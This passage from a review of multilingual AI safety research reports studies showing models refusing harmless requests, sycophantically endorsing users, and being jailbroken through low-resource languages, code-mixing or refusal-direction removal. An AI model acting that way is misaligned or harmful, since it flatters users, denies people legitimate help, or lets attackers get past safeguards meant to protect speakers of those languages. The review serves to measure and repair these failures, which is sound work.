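- γ (gamma), how much harder the language makes every request, for every model
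- τ (tau), how much harder this request is in this language, beyond what γ already covers
- α (alpha), how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones

English is the baseline, so δ, γ and τ are all zero there.

In an invented example, a model has θ = 3 and a request has α = 1, with every other term at zero. The bracket is then 3, and σ(3) is 0.953, so 4.7% of the model's answers are unsafe. If the same request is made in a language with γ = 0.5, where the request also has τ = 1, the bracket falls to 1.5 and 18.2% of the answers are unsafe.

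The same handicap produces a much smaller gap in a safer model. With θ = 6, the unsafe share rises from 0.25% to 1.1%. The handicap multiplies the odds of an unsafe answer by about 4.5 (e^1.5) in both models, but someone comparing percentage points would conclude that language hardly matters for the second model.

An unsafe share of 18.2% could also come from γ = 1.5 with τ = 0, or from δ = −1.5. The team needs many models and many requests to tell these explanations apart. If every model does worse on every request in Swahili, the estimate of γ goes up. If only one model does worse, its δ goes down, and if all the models do worse on a single request, that request gets a large τ. To fix the scale, Zhang and colleagues held τ close to zero for the 40 requests whose results were most similar across languages.

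The choice of reference requests is a weak point. In simulations where half of the requests became harder, the procedure chose worse reference requests than a random draw. It did much better in simulations closer to the real data, though up to 27% of its choices were still wrong. The total handicap for a request in a language is therefore better established than how it divides between γ and τ.

### Which models were least safe in English

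Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models from five developers on the 315 MultiJail requests in English, Chinese, Italian, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Vietnamese, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Most of the models are small and fast, such as GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ran most of them at several randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered each request ten times in each language, and GPT-5.2 graded the resulting 1.9 million or so answers.

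| Model family | Models | Configurations | Unsafe-response rate, all languages | Configurations least safe in English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT | 3 | 12 | 4.2–6.6% | 0 |
| Claude | 2 | 5 | 2.3–4.4% | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 24 | 3.5–11.8% | 0 |
| Grok | 4 | 16 | 5.3–28.1% | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 4 | 2.9–3.0% | 4 |

Twenty-two configurations had their highest unsafe-response rate in English. If each of the ten languages were equally likely to have the highest rate, we would expect about six. But some of these configurations share a model, since all the Grok configurations come from four models and all the DeepSeek ones from a single model. When Zhang and colleagues kept one configuration per model, English had the highest rate for 6 of the 16 models.

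Grok has the clearest gap between languages, with an unsafe-response rate of 22.0% in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. Its versions that reason before answering were much safer, but the languages ranked in the same order, from 10.0% in English to 6.8% in Bengali. Grok might have looked safer in Bengali because it failed to understand the prompts, so the team checked its answers in these four languages for signs of incomprehension. It found such signs in 2.2% of the answers, and correcting for them changed the rates by less than one percentage point. GPT models often had their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese, as the older research would predict.

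Across all the models together, the language of a request barely predicts whether the answer will be safe, partly because Grok's pattern cancels out the opposite pattern in other model families. Given one safe and one unsafe answer, a predictor that uses only the language ranks them correctly 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 94% for the full formula.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the exercise on XSafety, a different set of requests, and again found 22 configurations that were least safe in English, this time out of 53. They take this as a sign that the reversal is real. However, eight Grok configurations had dropped out of the group and eight GPT configurations had joined it, so which models are least safe in English depends partly on the test. They have no internal explanation for the reversal, but suggest that developers may have aimed for different balances between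 helpfulness and caution.

Models were, however, less consistent in low-resource languages. Over ten repetitions of each request, English had the fewest requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, and Javanese, Bengali and Swahili had the most. Running each request only once could easily give a misleading result in these languages. In Javanese and Swahili, 44% and 34% of requests outside the reference set were harder than in English by more than the language's general offset, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages, including Bengali.

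### Tests graded by native speakers

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a joint test led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Public bodies from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the European Union also took part. The participants translated over 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages: English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (deliberate attempts to get round a model's safeguards). An automated judge graded every answer, and people reviewed the grades in each language. Where they disagreed, the human verdict counted.

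On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. (The report doesn't specify which model is which.) Other languages, including Japanese and Mandarin as well as Swahili, were generally slightly behind English, within about 10 to 15%. Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest. In that category, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili.

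The choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of language. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on a single category of harm. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in the best of the other languages, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. In Cantonese, where participants had translated only part of the test, the models were as likely to give an unacceptable answer in English and an acceptable one in Cantonese as the reverse.

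These results come from a single run in each language, and Vij and colleagues describe them as indicative. Given how much answers varied between repetitions in the Stanford study, small differences in Swahili shouldn't carry much weight.

For *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) assembled 400 harmful requests in English and had them translated into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. More than half of the requests were newly written about Nigerian politics, ethnic relations and everyday materials. Two native speakers per language graded a sample of the answers from six models, recording separately whether each answer was harmful and whether the model had understood the request.

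| Model | Harmful: English | Harmful: Yoruba | Harmful: Pidgin | Understood: English | Understood: Yoruba | Understood: Pidgin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aya 101 | 60% | 25% | 48% | 68% | 28% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 6% | 12% | 98% | 92% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 41% | 23% | 50% | 72% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 74% | 31% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 11% | 46% | 82% | 8% | 50% |
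| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 1% | 28% | 99% | 8% | 87% |

Qwen3 gave almost no harmful answers in Yoruba, but this is weak evidence of safety because it understood only 8% of the requests and refused only 1%. In Pidgin, which shares much of its vocabulary with English, it understood 87% of the requests and gave harmful answers at twice its English rate. Llama 3.1 8B often repeated the Yoruba request word for word. It gave harmful answers to 11% of the Yoruba requests but understood only 8%, so it produced at least some of its harmful answers without understanding the request.

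Harmful answers increased for four of the six models in Pidgin but for only two in Yoruba, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B. Anyanwu and colleagues write that such answers increased for most models in the Nigerian languages, which is right for Pidgin but not for Yoruba. GPT-4o mini is the most worrying case because it refused 47% of the English requests and 1% of the Yoruba ones, and it understood most of the Yoruba.

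Refusals may also have distorted the comprehension scores. GPT-4o mini was scored as understanding only about half of the English requests, but it almost certainly understood more. It refused nearly half of them, probably in a stock sentence that gave the graders no evidence of comprehension, so its higher score in Yoruba may only reflect that it stopped refusing. Refusals don't explain the low Yoruba scores of Qwen3 and the Llama models, which hardly refused anything. Each figure in the table also rests on about 120 answers, so differences of less than about ten points could be chance.

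Gemini 2.0 Flash understood all three languages and was no more harmful in the Nigerian ones, so a model can work in Yoruba without becoming unsafe. But training a model on Yoruba doesn't ensure that it will understand the language. Aya 101's developers trained it on 101 languages, including Yoruba, and it understood 28% of the Yoruba requests.

### Malicious requests and ordinary questions

All of these tests measure how a model responds to someone who wants something harmful. They don't cover ordinary questions, such as a vegetable seller asking a chatbot about her daughter's fever. If a model's safeguards are weak in Javanese, someone who doesn't speak Javanese may exploit the weakness, and the victim may not speak it either. So a difference in refusal rates between languages doesn't by itself measure how much harm their speakers suffer.

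The number of requests of each kind also matters. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 requests in some language are malicious and 10,000 are about health (these figures are also invented). If the unsafe-response rate is 18.2% instead of 4.7%, malicious users get about 14 more harmful answers. If the model is wrong on 8% of the health questions instead of 5%, ordinary users get 300 more wrong answers. One harmful answer to a malicious user may still do far more damage than one wrong answer about a cough.

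Some refusals especially protect people who speak the language of the request. Someone who asks about self-harm is usually the person at risk. Fraudsters usually write in their victims' own language, and ethnic slurs and election rumours do most harm where people can read them. In the Nigerian study, 44% of Pidgin requests for stereotypes and discriminatory material got harmful answers, the highest rate of any category there.

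Other failures, such as sycophancy, can occur without bad intent. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. Shah, Singh and colleagues tested six open-weight models for it in 38 languages in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026). The models had 7 to 24 billion parameters, and the topics ranged from entertainment and politics to drug use and illegal activities.

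The models did not write anything in this test. For each prompt, the researchers prepared two replies, one that endorses the user's opinion and one that disagrees or declines, and calculated how probable the model finds each. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) given what comes before it. The score of a reply y to a prompt x is the average logarithm of these probabilities over its N tokens:

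S(x, y) = (1/N) Σ log P(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

If the agreeing reply scores higher, the model counts as sycophantic on that prompt. Shah and colleagues averaged the results over three groups of languages. The first group has languages with plenty of text, such as Spanish and Chinese. The second has languages with less text, including Hindi, Tamil and Urdu. The third has five languages that are almost absent from the data used to train assistants, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese.

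| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Almost absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Every model agreed more in the last group than in the first. The increase was about as large for drug use and illegal activities as for harmless topics, so any extra caution the models had learned about dangerous subjects did not narrow the gap. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, whose developers had given special attention to Indian languages, were about as sycophantic in the low-resource group as in the high-resource one, but much more sycophantic in languages their developers had not covered. This suggests that developers can close the gap for the languages they work on.

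The test depends on how well a model reads Khmer, although Shah and colleagues argue that it isolates alignment from fluency because the model never has to write a sentence in the language. A model that can't read the two replies has no basis for preferring either, and will pick the agreeing one about half the time if nothing else distinguishes them. Most of the increases in the table are towards 50%, which is what declining comprehension would produce. Guessing doesn't so easily explain the results above 70% that several models reached on the most dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao, though even there the models may have picked the agreeing reply because it was worded more simply. Testing the models on pairs of plain factual statements, one true and one false, would show how much of the effect comes from incomprehension.

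Whether a model endorses dangerous ideas at random or out of sycophancy may not matter much to a Khmer speaker, since random endorsement is no safer. It matters to a developer, who would have to teach the model Khmer to fix random endorsement and better judgement to fix sycophancy. The forced choice also differs from a real conversation, where the model could write a reply other than the two offered.

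There is less evidence on wrong health advice. Lemofouet and colleagues describe work by Inuwa-Dutse (2025), who found that GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, recommended toxic local products to Hausa speakers as safe for humans. This kind of failure would hurt ordinary users, and a test of whether models refuse harmful requests would not detect it, because the user's question is innocent. But a few examples don't show how often this happens, or whether the same model gives better answers in English.

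Refusing harmless requests also does damage, and safety scores can reward it. One of the supposedly harmful requests in MultiJail is for advice on how to stop criminals from using the user's credit card details, and a model that refuses is scored as safe. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the English wording of all 315 requests, and it classed 45 (14%) as harmless or mostly harmless.

### Mistranslated tests

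A mistranslated request can make a model look less safe than it is. The Stanford team had native speakers check 945 of MultiJail's translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They found 40 that were poor or unintelligible and another 66 with noticeable problems, 11% in total. MultiJail's makers had described the dataset as natively translated. One Bengali translation turned a question about selling drugs to children into one about selling them medicine.

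Across the whole dataset, translation quality explains only about 1% of the variation in τ, but the worst translation errors have a large effect on the extremes. Zhang and colleagues report that the largest language gaps cluster in physical harms such as theft and weapons, and that gaps are smaller for abstract subjects such as discrimination. Among the hundred largest values of τ, theft averages 4.0 and discrimination 2.2. But the seven highest theft values all come from one question about car theft, which used English slang that the Bengali version translated as "warming" the car. Without those values, the theft average drops to about 2.1. The higher average for weapons (2.7) doesn't depend on that question.

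Accurate translations can also fail as test prompts. The native speakers examined 30 accurate translations with extreme values of τ and judged that 12 involved something foreign to the culture, such as American social security numbers, or sounded less threatening than in English. In the joint test, the Canadian team that graded the Cantonese answers noted that a prompt meant to test copyright violation used a T.S. Eliot poem whose copyright had expired in Canada.

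Better translation removes some of these problems. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2026) translated seven sets of test questions into 11 languages, with automatic checks and repairs. Open models still refused inconsistently from one language to another, so bad translation probably doesn't fully explain the inconsistency. Translated tests can also miss failures. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compared translated requests with versions adapted to the local setting, and the adapted versions exposed failures in leading open models that the translations had not.

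### Automated judges

Researchers have little choice but to use another language model to grade 1.9 million answers. In the joint test, such a judge disagreed with people who speak the language on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. For English, Cantonese, Malay and Swahili, the figure was 5% or less. The amount of training text doesn't explain the order, since Japanese has far more than Swahili.

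The judge's most common error was to accept an answer because it opened with a warning, even though the answer then supplied the harmful information. Errors like this make a model look safer than it is. In Japanese, the disagreement between the judge and humans was also larger than the gap between languages that the test was meant to measure.

Politeness also makes responses harder to grade. Vij and colleagues note that models tended to avoid refusing directly in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where it would sound rude. Software that looks for phrases like "I can't help with that" would miss many refusals in these languages.

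Zhang and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-5.2, more thoroughly than most researchers do. Two of them graded 300 answers, and their verdicts on whether an answer was safe matched GPT-5.2's 93% and 97% of the time. But the sample included only 30 answers per language, and native speakers took part only for Chinese, Thai and Bengali. For the other languages the graders relied on Google Translate, so the perfect agreement reported for Swahili is between GPT-5.2 and people reading a machine translation.

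Two other models also regraded some of the answers. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge, GPT-4o mini's unsafe-response rate rose from 6.6% to 9.7%, Grok's from 28.8% to 32.7% and DeepSeek's from 2.8% to 3.6%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o mini's rate also rose, by 1.3 points, while the other two rates fell. Only GPT-4o mini's rate rose under both replacement judges, which would fit the original judge being lenient towards its own family, though three configurations are too few to establish this. Changing the judge can move a model's rate by as much as the gap between the highest and lowest rates in the GPT family.

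The joint test's successor, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), examines AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, in English and eight other languages. It uses two automated judges, and people check both. Anyanwu and colleagues avoided the problem by having native speakers do the grading, which is also why their sample is so small.

### Old models, small models and missing filters

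None of these studies tests the strongest models available at the end of 2026. The joint test used Gemma 2, which dates from 2024, as do four of the six models in the Nigerian study. Shah and colleagues used small open models because they needed the probability of each token, which the leading commercial models don't provide in full. They also argue that these are the models people run on their own devices where connections are poor. This is a fair point about local adaptations, but hundreds of millions of people in India, Brazil and elsewhere use commercial chatbots over the internet, and the sycophancy results may not apply to those chatbots.

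A finished product may also have filters around the model, which could make up for the model's weaknesses in a language or add errors of their own. It is still unclear whether the gap between languages comes from the models, the filters or both, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief on weapons and hacking risks from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. The Forum recommends testing the model and the product separately, and checking automated judges in each language before relying on them.

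Developers could settle much of this by testing their newest models with and without filters, but the results they publish are less detailed. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from 2025, reports single-turn safety tests in English only. The company's later tests of Claude Mythos Preview found minimal differences between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, all of them more common online than Yoruba or Javanese. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives a single multilingual safety figure for several languages together, a change of less than 0.2 percentage points from Gemini 3.0 Pro. Readers can't tell from this how often the model gives an unsafe answer in any language.

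Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, released in 2026, has a high rate of harmless answers to harmful requests and one of the lowest rates of needless refusal among recent models. Both could be true overall even if the model did far worse in Amharic, because a language that makes up a small share of the test requests hardly affects the average.

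## Why does safety training carry over unevenly between languages?

A model that answers harmful requests in Hausa because it can't read the language well needs more Hausa text, but one that recognises the harm and answers anyway may need only a small adjustment. The two problems look the same in the model's answers, so researchers have tried to find which stage of building a model causes the failure.

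### Scarce text and split words

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, started with LLaMA 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, before it had any safety training. They gave it harmful requests in five high-resource languages and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu). They then machine-translated English safety data into the other languages and trained the model on it, first by fine-tuning on good answers and then by reinforcement learning, in which a second model scores the first one's answers. They also tested Meta's own chat version.

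| Version of LLaMA 2 7B | Harmful: high-resource | Harmful: low-resource | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 21.4 |

The gap between languages is small at first and widens during safety training, which helps most in the languages the model already handles well. The low-resource languages had their own translated copies of the safety data, so a lack of examples can't explain the gap. Shen and colleagues attribute it to the scarcity of text in the earlier stage of training, when the model learns the languages. That is plausible, but the translations may also have been worse in Kamba than in French. The rates are also rough because they leave out irrelevant answers, which made up more than 60% of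 the total everywhere except in the chat version's high-resource languages.

Scarce training text also affects how a model splits words. Developers usually build a model's vocabulary of tokens from the most frequent character sequences in its training text. A common English word gets its own token, while an Amharic word may break into many fragments, and the model has seen few examples of what those fragments mean together. Many services charge by the token, so the extra fragments also raise the user's bill. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026), a review of 207 studies, cites a 2023 estimate that the same exchange can cost up to 5.6 times as much in some non-Latin scripts. Newer vocabularies may well have reduced that difference.

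### What a reward model does

A reward model stands in for the human raters, who can't judge every practice answer that an assistant writes. Developers train it to predict which of two answers a rater would pick. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a single number, r(x, y). The difference between two of these numbers sets the predicted chance that a person would prefer the first answer:

P(first preferred) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

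Here σ is the same function as in the Stanford team's formula for safe responses, so equal scores mean a 50% chance.

*RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this going wrong. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored a safe and an unsafe answer to a request for lessons in hotwiring cars. The safe answer scored higher in English and Hindi, but in Bodo, a language of north-eastern India, it scored −3.64 and the unsafe one −2.45. By the formula, those scores give a 23% chance that a person would prefer the safe answer, so an assistant trained on them would learn to give the lesson.

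Reward models make such mistakes partly because few people have judged answers in Bodo. Ghosal and colleagues call large collections of judgments in such languages prohibitively expensive, but the labels themselves need not be. For *TukaBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for African languages, three native speakers of each of six languages each labelled 250 model answers at 20 cents a label, for a total of 900 dollars before any fees or recruiting. A training set needs far more labels, as well as pairs of answers to judge, but a large developer could afford it. Native speakers also don't always agree. In Amharic, the three annotators chose three different labels for 36 of the 250 answers.

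Machine translation is the usual substitute, and it introduces its own errors. Native speakers who checked Swahili prompts for *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the software had invented the word "Msikh" for a Sikh, when the Swahili word is "Mkalasinga". A reward model trained on such text learns from words that native speakers don't use.

### Where the 49–50% figure comes from

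Lucas and colleagues report that reward models pick the better answer only 49–50% of the time in low-resource languages, which is no better than chance. At that accuracy, reinforcement learning pushes the assistant towards the worse answer about as often as towards the better one, and more of this training can't fix that.

Both ends of the range come from Shen and colleagues' experiments rather than from many studies. They trained their reward model in two ways, and its accuracy averaged 49.4% and 49.9% over the low-resource languages. Its accuracy was also poor in the high-resource languages, at only 63–66%. That may be why reinforcement learning undid part of the benefit of fine-tuning in both groups.

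Lucas and colleagues do say that the figure comes mainly from this one source and needs replication. Elsewhere they write that it holds regardless of a model's scale, which an experiment on one small model can't show. They also cite M-RewardBench, a multilingual test of reward models, but *Lost in Translation* (2026) notes that none of its 23 languages counts as low-resource. (The review also opens with examples of GPT-5's behaviour in Javanese and cites Shen and colleagues for them, who tested GPT-4.)

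Newer reward models still struggle to tell safe answers from unsafe ones in some languages. Ghosal and colleagues tested two on translated pairs of safe and unsafe answers in Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia. The larger model preferred the safer answer between 44% and 63% of the time, and the smaller one between 52% and 54%. Choosing at random would give 50%.

Reward models have a different problem in better-resourced languages. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested eight automated judges, four of them reward models, on the same content in 23 languages. The reward models often ranked more than 90% of pairs correctly, but they gave higher scores to the languages with less text. One of them, the larger model from Ghosal and colleagues' test, ranked 93% of pairs correctly on safety questions in English and 87% in Ukrainian. But with a single cut-off for all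 languages, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. A filter with that cut-off would let through much more harmful material in Ukrainian. The bias should mostly cancel out in reinforcement learning, which compares answers to the same prompt, unless the assistant learns to raise its score by switching languages.

Reward models seem to rate answers no better than chance in languages such as Bodo, but not in all non-English languages. They also can't fully explain the gap, because it appears with fine-tuning, which doesn't use a reward model. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning cut harmful answers by 20 points in high-resource languages but by only 10 in low-resource ones.

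### What a refusal direction is

To find out whether a model recognises a harmful request, researchers can look inside it. At each layer of its network, a language model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, which works like a position in a space with several thousand dimensions. Researchers take the average position h for a set of harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones:

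r = mean h(harmful) − mean h(harmless)

The result is an arrow pointing from harmless to harmful. How far a new request lies along this arrow gives it a harmfulness score.

The arrow also affects what the model does. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that erasing the component along this arrow from the model's internal numbers makes the model answer requests it would normally refuse, while adding the arrow makes it refuse harmless ones. This is why the arrow is called the "refusal direction".

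### Do models recognise the harm?

Three studies have compared refusal directions across languages, and their titles seem to contradict one another.

| Study | Models (7–9 billion parameters in the main tests) | Languages | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* | Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 | 14, including Yoruba | Harmful requests answered after removing or adding the direction |
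| Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* | The same three | 23, including Yoruba, Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer and Sinhala | How well the direction ranks harmful requests above harmless ones |
| Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* | Llama, Qwen2.5, Mistral, AfriqueQwen | Twi, Hausa, Amharic, Swahili | Share of the English direction that remains |

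Wang and colleagues took the refusal direction from English and removed it while the models worked in other languages. Refusals collapsed in all of them, and directions from German, Chinese and Thai had the same effect. Refusal was already weak in Yoruba, where the three models answered between 57% and 83% of harmful requests before the removal. Adding the English direction to Gemma cut the share it answered in Yoruba from 58% to 28%, while the share in most other languages fell to zero. The paper's claim of universality therefore covers only languages in which the models already refuse reliably, as its full title indicates.

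Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training fails outside English because models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly in other languages. But their separation scores don't explain the failures in Yoruba. Llama separated the two kinds of request more clearly in Yoruba (0.32) than in German (0.22), yet it answered 83% of the harmful requests in Yoruba and under 4% in German.

Aziz and colleagues scored requests along a direction averaged over ten high-resource languages. In most languages, a random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time, and even the weakest results were far above chance. But harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages, so fewer of them reached the range in which the model refuses. On this account, the model can fail to refuse harmful requests in these languages even though it still distinguishes them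 from harmless ones.

Oppong and colleagues calculated the direction separately in each language and measured how much of the English one it contains:

retained share = (r_English · r_other) ÷ (r_English · r_English)

Eleven of the 12 model-language combinations listed for Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5 retained less than 10%. The exception was Swahili in Llama, which retained 27%.

This result is compatible with good ranking, because a weak signal can still separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose that in English harmful requests score 10 on average, harmless ones score 0, and the model refuses anything above 5. In another language, harmful requests average only 1, so the signal is 10% as strong as in English. Harmless requests still average 0, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. A random harmful request in that language still outscores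 a random harmless one 92% of the time, but the model refuses practically none of the harmful requests.

The negative shares are harder to reconcile with the findings of Aziz and colleagues. Six of the 12 shares were below zero, which means that harmful requests scored slightly lower than harmless ones along the English direction. These included Amharic and Swahili in Qwen2.5, at about −1%, but Aziz and colleagues found good ranking in both languages in a Qwen2.5 model. The choice of layer can't explain this difference, since one team looked at layer 15 and the other at layer 16. It might for Llama, where Aziz and colleagues used layer 10 and Oppong and colleagues examined layers 14 to 24. The teams also used different prompts, and one derived the direction from ten languages while the other used English alone.

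Aziz and colleagues have the stronger evidence, because when they changed the direction, the model's refusals changed too. Oppong and colleagues only measured it, and they warn that split-up Amharic words may have distorted their results. Running both sets of prompts through the same model, at the same layers, would settle most of the disagreement. None of the three studies tests a leading commercial model, whose inner workings outsiders can't see.

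### Repairs and what they cost

If scarce text causes the gap between languages, more text should narrow it. Shen and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of LLaMA 2 whose developers had continued its training on multilingual text. The rate of harmful answers in low-resource languages fell from 70.6% to 68.2%. It fell by the same 2.4 points in high-resource languages, so the gap didn't narrow.

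Lucas and colleagues recommend building safety into this early stage and cite a harm reduction of 78–89%. But the work they cite describes Aya, a model fine-tuned on instructions, so if anything it is evidence for later training. Their own experiment also supports later training. They tested 20 safety filters on 50 dialects of English, and average accuracy was 67.1%, compared with 82.8% for standard American English. Fine-tuning on dialect examples reduced the overall gap to 0.2 points or less, although the filters still missed more harmful content in six of the dialects. Showing the filters eight examples also nearly closed the gap, but mostly by lowering accuracy on standard English to 67.7%.

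To improve reward models whose accuracy is near chance, Ghosal and colleagues trained a search tool to pick helpful examples from related languages, such as Hindi and Bengali, for the reward model to read before scoring an answer. The larger model's accuracy on safety pairs rose from 43.8% to 67.9% in Santali and from 54.3% to 64.3% in Bodo, so it was still wrong about a third of the time. Ghosal and colleagues didn't train an assistant with the improved scores, so the effect on refusals is unknown. Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, first train a model on judgments from other languages so that it can adapt to a new one with only 100 judgments. They report win-rate gains of up to 33.4% over other methods, but a win rate measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers, and safety is only one part of that preference.

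Aziz and colleagues tested a fix based on their diagnosis. They used a small classifier to label each request as harmful or harmless from the model's internal numbers. The software then adds the direction for harmful requests and removes it for harmless ones, leaving the model's weights unchanged. They calibrated the classifier with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language. The table gives averages over the six low-resource languages, with the high-resource rate for comparison.

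| Model | Harmful refused, high-resource | Harmful refused, low-resource: before → after | Harmless refused, low-resource: before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 28.8% → 62.7% | 13.5% → 20.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 70.3% → 90.8% | 10.1% → 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 32.5% → 48.0% | 5.9% → 6.5% |
| All three | 87.9% | 43.9% → 67.2% | 9.8% → 12.7% |

After the repair, Gemma nearly matches its performance in high-resource languages, which is good evidence that it was already detecting the harm. Llama doesn't come close, and the repair made it worse when the local examples were left out. About two-thirds of Qwen's remaining failures were requests that the classifier flagged but the model answered anyway, even after the software added the direction. The diagnosis in the paper's title therefore fits Gemma much better than Llama or Qwen.

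The averages also obscure some cases where needless refusals rose sharply. In Sinhala, Qwen refused 74.7% of harmful requests after the repair, up from 41.4%, but it also refused 25.6% of harmless ones, up from 11.6%.

### What translation cannot fix

A service could work around this by translating each message into English and running an English filter on it. Lucas and colleagues accept that this catches obvious violations, but it works less well when the harm depends on local context, as with a caste slur that has no English equivalent. The extra step also adds delay and expense where connections are poor.

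Standard filters miss some of these harms even in English. In *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*, Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) summarise tests covering 11 cultures, in which small and medium-sized models got acceptable toxicity scores but local annotators judged some answers insensitive or harmful. Examples include dismissive accounts of local customs and one-sided answers about politics. Fine-tuning on local people's preferences, which translation could not have supplied, substantially reduced such answers. Banerjee and colleagues also report that when developers correct a fact in English, the correction often doesn't carry over to Hindi, Tamil or Kannada.

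Code-mixing causes a larger failure. Banerjee and colleagues describe experiments in which harmful requests succeeded about 9% of the time in English and about 69% when rephrased in a mixture of languages. The models' attention had shifted from words such as "violence" to harmless parts of the sentence. A correction that shifts it back recovered about 80% of the lost safety. If that means 80% of the 60-point rise, about one harmful request in five would still succeed. They give no figure for needless refusals after the correction.

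Setting a separate cut-off for each language to correct generous scoring also fails with mixed language, because the software first has to identify the language. When Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi content in English sentences, a standard tool labelled 44% of the results as English, and the acceptance rate rose from 50% to 75%.

The evidence on local idiom is less clear. Oppong and colleagues had native speakers rewrite literal translations as people in their communities would say them. This made little difference on average, but the models gave a standard refusal phrase a probability of only about 1% for both versions, so idiom could hardly have lowered it further. In *LSR*, Faruna (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English and 35–55% in four Nigerian languages with local framing. The English versions had no such framing, so the test can't separate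 the effect of idiom from that of language.

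## What does automated lending to informal workers show?

A credit-scoring model works on numbers, such as the size and timing of payments, so it is hardly affected by the poor handling of languages such as Hausa or Swahili that makes chatbots less reliable. Its behavior depends more on what developers train it to predict and whose loans it learns from.

A lender finds out within weeks who has repaid, which makes repayment a convenient target. It rarely finds out whether a loan left the borrower better off, and it never finds out whether the people it refused would have paid.

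### How a lender scores someone without a payslip

The Kenyan vegetable seller has no payslip and may have no file at a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment records from many lenders. But her phone records show when she calls people, how often she buys airtime and how money moves through her mobile wallet.

The lender turns these records into features, numbers that each summarise one habit. Björkegren and Grissen (2019) did the founding work on this method in *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, deriving about 5,500 features from call and text records alone. Some measure whether a person's phone use is erratic, growing or shrinking. Others measure cycles, because a monthly rhythm suggests a salary and a weekly one may follow market days. If people return a borrower's calls, she may have friends who would help her through a bad month.

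Next, the lender needs past customers whose outcomes it knows. It labels each one as repaid or defaulted, with a deadline of its own choosing, and fits a model that predicts the label from the features. The simplest kind is a logistic scorecard:

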